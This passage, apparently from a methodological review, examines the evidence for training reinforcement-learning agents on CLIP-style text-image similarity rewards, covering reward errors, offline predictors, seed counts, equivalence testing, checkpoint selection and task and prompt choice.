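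False positives are probably not the only cause. The Crafter agents had to follow a fixed list of instructions for mining a diamond, which did not cover zombie attacks, and the researchers acknowledge that these instructions held the agents back. The precision figure is also uncertain. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.76 for the same model, but a precision of 0.98 and the reported recall of 0.98 would give an F1 score of 0.98, unless the researchers averaged the figures in different ways.

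Even an accurate precision figure can mislead, because precision depends on how common successes are. Suppose half of the test examples are successes and the model detects 97% of them. A precision of 0.98 then means that it wrongly rewards about 2% of failures. If only one step in 1,000 is a success during training, a model with the same error rates gives the agent about 20 false rewards for every true one, and its precision drops to about 5%.

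A simulated experiment in Montezuma's Revenge avoids the problems with the Crafter result. The researchers replaced CLIP with rewards calculated from the game's internal state, so they could control the errors. The agent had to get through three rooms and leave by a particular door. With a novelty reward alone, it succeeded every time. The researchers then added one of three rewards for reaching intermediate targets:

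- Accurate rewards, given in the right order, kept success at 100% and made learning slightly faster.
- Small extra rewards for coming near a target reduced success to 73%.
- Rewards for completing the steps in any order reduced success to 17%.

In the last case, the agents kept returning to the door for the reward attached to the final instruction, although they could not open it without the key. This reward would probably still have correlated well with the accurate one, because both were given for the same events. In theory, agents would also have received the most reward by completing every step, but neither property helped them when they were stuck at the door.

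Rewarding a near miss is not harmful in itself. Dense hand-coded rewards do it all the time, and a well-designed one keeps rising until the goal, so the agent always gains by continuing. In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, an agent could collect the extra rewards anywhere in a circle around each target, even while falling off a nearby cliff. These games also require long sequences of steps and give few rewards of their own, which the researchers say may exaggerate the effect. The effect should be smaller in a task such as opening a drawer with a single pull.

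The paper's remedy rewards the agent once when the score passes a high threshold, and gives smaller rewards for instructions that the model seems to detect all the time. For the single-frame reward, this raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5 and the Montezuma score from 0.142 to 0.162. It lowered the Crafter score, because survival there requires repeating actions such as drinking. All three scores were still below those from the novelty reward alone.

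Later methods, including MARVL with its threshold, have also tried to limit the damage from wrong rewards. Luu and colleagues trained their reward network with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, which helped more than any other change they made to the standard rating method. Ghosh and colleagues filtered out preferences that did not match the reward network's predictions, but this did not work without human labels. If the network has learned the same mistakes as the image-text model, comparing their outputs will not reveal those mistakes.

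### When better scores came with better policies

Defenders of offline measures can argue that even a rough predictor is useful, and that better scores often come with better policies. Rocamonde and colleagues report that EPIC distance to human labels correlated well with how well trained agents performed. In their kneeling experiment, only the model with the lowest distance produced a successful agent. Larger models also showed a wider gap between the average scores of kneeling and non-kneeling frames.

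This result is encouraging, but it comes from only four models. Three of them failed, so the experiment cannot show whether EPIC distance ranked those three correctly. A random ranking would have put the successful model first one time in four. Goal-baseline regularization also improved the distance on kneeling, especially for the smaller models, but the paper does not report whether this change let any of them train a successful agent.

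Luu and colleagues used Gemini rather than CLIP. They asked it to rate the frames of an expert opening a drawer, repeated this ten times, and tried scales with two, three and four levels. The three-level ratings were the most consistent and generally rose as the drawer opened. With two or four levels, Gemini sometimes gave a poor rating to a finished state. Agents trained on the three-level ratings also did best on this task, so checking the ratings of one expert attempt would have been a quick way to pick the right scale.

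Of the offline measures in these studies, plotting the score along the way to the goal has the best record of predicting training success. The plots matched the training results for CartPole, for both versions of MountainCar, and for LIV before and after adaptation, and they mostly matched in the comparison by Luu and colleagues. In the standard MountainCar, the plot revealed a problem that checking only the position of the peak would have missed.

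This record is based on researchers looking at curves, often when they already knew how training had gone, rather than on a measured success rate for the method. It is also more useful for rejecting rewards than for approving them. A noisy or falling curve is a good reason not to start a long training run, but some failure might score even higher when the curve is smooth.

EPIC distance is defined more precisely but has less evidence behind it, from one task and four models. Comparing pairs of frames from poor attempts covers the kinds of states where agents get stuck, but Roy and colleagues did not test whether it predicts training results. A direct comparison would compute all three measures for a few dozen rewards, train several agents on each reward, and check which measure best predicted the agents' success rates.

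Until someone does this, the safest addition to a plot is probably a short trial run, in which the researcher trains an agent briefly on the score and then looks at the highest-scoring frames. Cui and colleagues also looked only at the top-scoring frames in their simulated kitchen ranking test, but those frames came from stored attempts. An agent trained on the score is more likely to find the states that the score overrates.

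## Do the results hold across tasks, seeds and checkpoints?

The published runs show that the plain CLIP score often fails on robot arms, but there are too few of them to show that any text-based reward matches a hand-coded one. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Most of the CLIP studies trained between two and five agents per reward.

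### What each study ran

The table covers six studies that trained agents on a similarity score, either alone or combined with a task reward.

| Study | Tasks and how the researchers chose them | Seeds per reward | Evaluation episodes | Checkpoint reported | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoudieh and colleagues | Double pendulum and three planar block or puck tasks; reason not stated | 3 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
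| Rocamonde and colleagues, classic control | Two popular benchmarks, one with two renderings | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Rocamonde and colleagues, humanoid | Eight poses, mostly without an existing reward | 4, or 2 for model sizes | 100 | Highest CLIP reward | None |
| Sontakke and colleagues, text tasks | Three from Meta-World, plus two harder ones; reason not stated | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | Highest true reward | Not in the main text |
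| Wang and colleagues | Seven, from simple control to cloth and water | 5 | Not stated | Whole learning curve | Standard error |
| Fu and colleagues | All ten in MT10, a ready-made Meta-World set | 5 | Probably 10 | End of training | Standard deviation |
| Luu and colleagues | Three from Meta-World, following earlier work, and 20 from ALFRED | 3 | 10, or 100 in ALFRED | Whole learning curve | Standard deviation |

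The "probably 10" is an inference. When the goal position changed between episodes, every single-task average that Fu and colleagues reported was a multiple of 2%, as it would be with five runs of 10 episodes each.

Rocamonde and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used for classic control, but a single lucky seed can't explain their result. They reached 100% success at most values of the regularization strength $\alpha$, and each value needed at least one new training run.

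For the humanoid tasks, the rater sorted each 100-step episode into one of five groups, for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 correct steps. The main text counts an episode as a success if it has at least 50 correct steps, but the appendix requires more than 50. This small inconsistency could change the 64% success rate reported for hands on hips.

### Why a missing difference is not parity

Even if three agents trained on each reward have similar average success, one reward could still be much better than the other. If success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the difference is $20\sqrt{2/3} \approx 16$ points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 45 points in each direction. With five agents per reward, it still extends 29 points.

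An exact permutation test shows the same problem without assuming anything about the spread. The test takes the six results, splits them into two groups of three in every possible way, and counts how many splits give a difference at least as large as the real one. The number of splits is

$$\binom{6}{3} = 20$$

The most extreme outcome is that all three hand-coded agents beat all three CLIP agents. The mirror image, with the labels swapped, is equally extreme, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

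$$p = \frac{2}{20} = 0.1$$

With three seeds per reward, this test can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold on any single task, however badly the CLIP agents do. The smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, with four seeds per reward and 2/252, or about 0.008, with five.

Counting successful runs doesn't help much either. If all three CLIP agents solve the task, the lower end of the exact 95% interval is the success probability $q$ at which three successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

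$$q^3 = 0.025, \qquad q = \sqrt[3]{0.025} \approx 0.29$$

Three successes out of three are compatible with a reward that trains a good agent as little as 29% of the time. Five out of five would raise this lower limit to 48%, and ten out of ten to 69%.

Small samples can also produce ties when the rewards differ. Suppose the hand-coded reward works in 90% of runs and the CLIP reward in 60%. With three runs each, the CLIP reward has at least as many successful runs 34% of the time, so a researcher who takes a tie or a CLIP win as parity would often be wrong.

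### What an equivalence test would need

To support a claim of parity, a study has to state in advance the largest difference it would consider negligible, called the margin, $\Delta$. An equivalence test succeeds only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. Running fewer seeds makes parity harder to claim because it usually widens the interval.

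If the two rewards really are equally good and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs, the number of runs per reward for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{17\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The 1.645 comes from the 90% interval and the 1.282 from the 80% chance of passing. The formula uses the normal approximation, so the smallest numbers below are slightly too low.

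| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per reward, margin of 10 points | Runs per reward, margin of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 18 | 5 |
| 20 points | 69 | 18 |
| 30 points | 155 | 39 |
| 40 points | 275 | 69 |

The bottom row is realistic for a reward that works only sometimes. When Fu and colleagues added the plain CLIP score to a sparse reward, the standard deviation on each task was 0, 40 or 49 points. Five runs give exactly these values if each trained agent either always succeeds or always fails. In that case, a reported success rate of 60% means that three of the five runs worked, and the exact 95% confidence interval is 15% to 95%.

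Establishing parity takes far fewer runs if both rewards work almost every time. On the door-opening task with changing goals, the full FuRL method averaged 96% with a standard deviation of 8 points. If a dense reward were equally reliable, about 11 runs of each would be enough to establish parity within a margin of 10 points. The best place to test parity is therefore a task that the hand-coded agent nearly always solves, which also avoids comparison with a weak reference.

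### The evidence of failure is stronger

The same small samples can give good evidence that CLIP and hand-coded rewards don't perform equally well, because the differences are larger and point the same way on several tasks. Mahmoudieh and colleagues ran only three seeds per manipulation task, so none of the plain CLIP score's three failures against the oracle could be statistically significant on its own.

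A permutation test can combine the three tasks by shuffling the labels separately within each one, which gives $20^3 = 8{,}000$ arrangements. If every oracle run beat every plain-score run, the two-sided p-value is 2/8,000, or 0.00025. The paper reports only averages, so the runs may have overlapped, but the plain score failed so clearly that this is unlikely.

Fu and colleagues tested the similarity score without a task reward in 50 runs, five on each of ten tasks, and every run had a final success rate of 0%. If all runs had the same chance of success, the exact 95% confidence interval for that chance would extend from 0% to 7%. For a single task, with only five runs, the interval would extend to 52%. The results are good evidence that the score rarely works across these tasks, but not that it can't work on a particular one.

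On the humanoid, success jumps from 0% to 100% with the largest model, but the effect of model size is less certain than this suggests. With two runs per model, the four runs of ViT-bigG-14 and ViT-H-14 can be split between the models in only six ways, so the minimum p-value for comparing them is 1/3. Grouping the three smaller models compares ViT-bigG-14's two successes with their six failures and gives an exact p-value of 1/28, or about 0.04. But a researcher would choose that grouping after seeing which model worked, so even this p-value is too low.

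### Picking the run and the checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the agent saved during training. Rocamonde and colleagues saved one every 128,000 steps, or about 78 per humanoid run and more than 300 over four seeds. They evaluated the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward.

If half of all runs succeed and the CLIP reward always ranks a successful run above a failed one, the selected run fails only when all four do:

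$$1 - 0.5^4 \approx 0.94$$

If a method succeeds in half of its runs, reporting only the highest-scoring of four runs would make it look successful 94% of the time, although a user who trained one agent would succeed only half the time. The rate is this high only if the selection score ranks successful runs above failed ones. If the score is unrelated to success, the selected run succeeds 50% of the time. If the score always ranks failed runs higher, the selected run succeeds only when all four do, which happens 6% of the time.

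The humanoid rule is fair in one important respect, because a user who has only the sentence could apply it too. It requires three more training runs, so learning a pose takes 40 million steps instead of 10 million. The 100 rated episodes measure the selected policy well. If it succeeded in all of them, the lower end of the 95% interval for its success rate is 96%. But the episodes all come from one trained agent, so they provide almost no evidence about how often training produces a good one.

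Sontakke and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best model, but a user outside a simulator would not have that reward. Inspecting the checkpoints by eye would add human feedback to a method meant to need only a sentence. The reported first-stage agents therefore show that training on the video score produced a good policy at some point, but they don't show that a user could have identified it.

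Choosing the best checkpoint by the true measure can also overstate an agent's skill, because some checkpoints score well by chance. Suppose an agent's real success rate stays at 30% and a researcher evaluates 20 checkpoints with 10 episodes each. The best of the 20 results will average about 58%. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new episodes removes this bias. Wang and colleagues and Luu and colleagues don't rely on choosing a checkpoint for their main comparisons, because they show success or return throughout training.

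### Which of Meta-World's 50 tasks

Published studies have tested agents trained on the plain CLIP score alone on at least three of the 50 tasks: Drawer Open, Soccer and Sweep Into. Wang and colleagues tested all three, and Luu and colleagues repeated the tests with different results. The ten tasks in the FuRL study might raise the total to 12, since Drawer Open appears in both sets, but Fu and colleagues usually used LIV, so their test without a task reward may not have used CLIP.

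Three tasks are a small sample, even if the score fails on all of them. If the researchers had picked the tasks at random, three failures would make it unlikely that the score works on more than about 30 of the 50 tasks, and twelve failures would lower that limit to about nine. They did not pick at random, so these limits are only a rough guide.

The tasks were not all too hard for the algorithm. In the FuRL study, agents with only a sparse reward and a fixed goal give a rough measure of difficulty:

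| Success with the sparse reward alone | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 100% | Close a drawer |
| 50–80% | Open a door, reach, close a window, open a window |
| 20% | Open a drawer |
| 0% | Press a button from above, push, pick and place, insert a peg |

Half of these tasks could be learned without a dense reward in at least half of the runs, but the similarity score alone solved none of them. Drawer Open, the task that recurs most often, is harder than most of the learnable ones but far from the hardest. The set doesn't include Soccer or Sweep Into, so it doesn't measure their difficulty.

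Two studies got opposite results on closing a drawer. Sontakke and colleagues report that their text-trained agent succeeded, while Fu and colleagues report 0% success for agents trained only on a single-frame similarity score. Sontakke and colleagues scored whole videos, used PPO and selected a checkpoint by the true reward. Fu and colleagues scored every step, used SAC and reported the agents at the end of training. The video model may well be better at recognizing a closing motion, but selecting a checkpoint by the true reward could account for part of the difference.

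Task choice can favor a method even when no one hides results. Sontakke and colleagues tested text rewards in Meta-World, where their video model had matched sentences to tasks well. In Franka Kitchen, where they describe the match as poor, they used demonstration videos instead. This is a sensible way to use the model, but the text results therefore come from an environment where the researchers had reason to expect success.

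Studies that include CLIP as a baseline, by contrast, tend to choose tasks that suit their own method. Those tasks aren't necessarily bad for CLIP, but the researchers have no reason to look for tasks where CLIP does best. A ready-made set such as MT10 avoids both problems.

### Wording and camera angle

None of the six studies trained manipulation agents on the plain CLIP score with several wordings of the same goal. Wang and colleagues gave CLIP the sentence "The green cube is in the hole", but gave the larger model in their own method the goal "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole". They call the two sets of goals almost identical in meaning, though the first wording describes a finished state and the second describes progress. They did not swap the wordings to test whether this difference affected the results.

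Prompt design did matter for the larger model. Wang and colleagues' standard method first asks the model to describe and compare two images, then asks which is better. When they combined these steps into one prompt, success fell on three of the four tasks they tested. CLIP produces a score without such reasoning, so the size of this effect doesn't carry over to CLIP.

Some prompts may reflect unreported tuning. For closing a door, Sontakke and colleagues used "robot closing black box", which is an odd description of a door but may fit what the simulator shows. They don't report a result for "robot closing door". A user without the true reward might not know to choose the less natural wording. Trying several prompts and keeping the best has the same effect as picking the best of several runs.

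The humanoid study suggests that rewording the prompt cannot fix every failure. For the three poses that did not reach 100%, Rocamonde and colleagues tried other prompts and training settings but saw no major improvement. They don't list the alternatives, so it is hard to judge how thorough the search was.

Evidence on camera angle in manipulation is also indirect. Wang and colleagues moved the camera to center the target object but did not train agents with the original view for comparison. Roy and colleagues found that an untuned model's score depended on the view but did not train any agents. The better camera added only 9 points on the humanoid, but the effect could be larger where a robot arm blocks the view of a small object.

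Researchers could test this directly on one task that the agent trained with the hand-coded reward reliably solves, such as closing a drawer. They would train agents with CLIP rewards for every combination of five sentences and three camera positions. With five seeds per combination, that is 75 runs. They would have to report all 15 combinations, since the best one alone would again be a selected result.

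### Were more seeds affordable?

For the humanoid, computing time is a good reason not to run more seeds, because the program has to render and encode an image for every step it scores. Training eight poses with four seeds each and 10 million steps per run requires scoring 320 million frames. At the 5 milliseconds per frame that *Reward-Zero* reports for a small CLIP model, scoring them one at a time would take more than 18 days, and ViT-bigG-14 is much larger.

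The main results also required one person to judge 800 episodes, and Rocamonde and colleagues say they did not study regularization on the failed poses more thoroughly because of the cost of human evaluation. Training on the standing-up task could have avoided the need for human rating, since that task has a built-in reward.

Compute is a weaker reason for using few seeds on smaller tasks. A CartPole run of 3 million steps needs less than a third as many frames as a humanoid run, and the Meta-World runs in the FuRL study lasted a million steps. At the reported 3 hours per FuRL run, ten seeds on each of three tasks would take about 90 hours, or less than a day on four machines. McLean and colleagues used ten seeds in their Meta-World experiments, although their rewards did not require encoding images.

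Limited compute also doesn't justify leaving out the number of seeds or the checkpoint rule. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, accept that many researchers can do only a few runs per task. They recommend combining runs across tasks and reporting confidence intervals, neither of which requires extra training.
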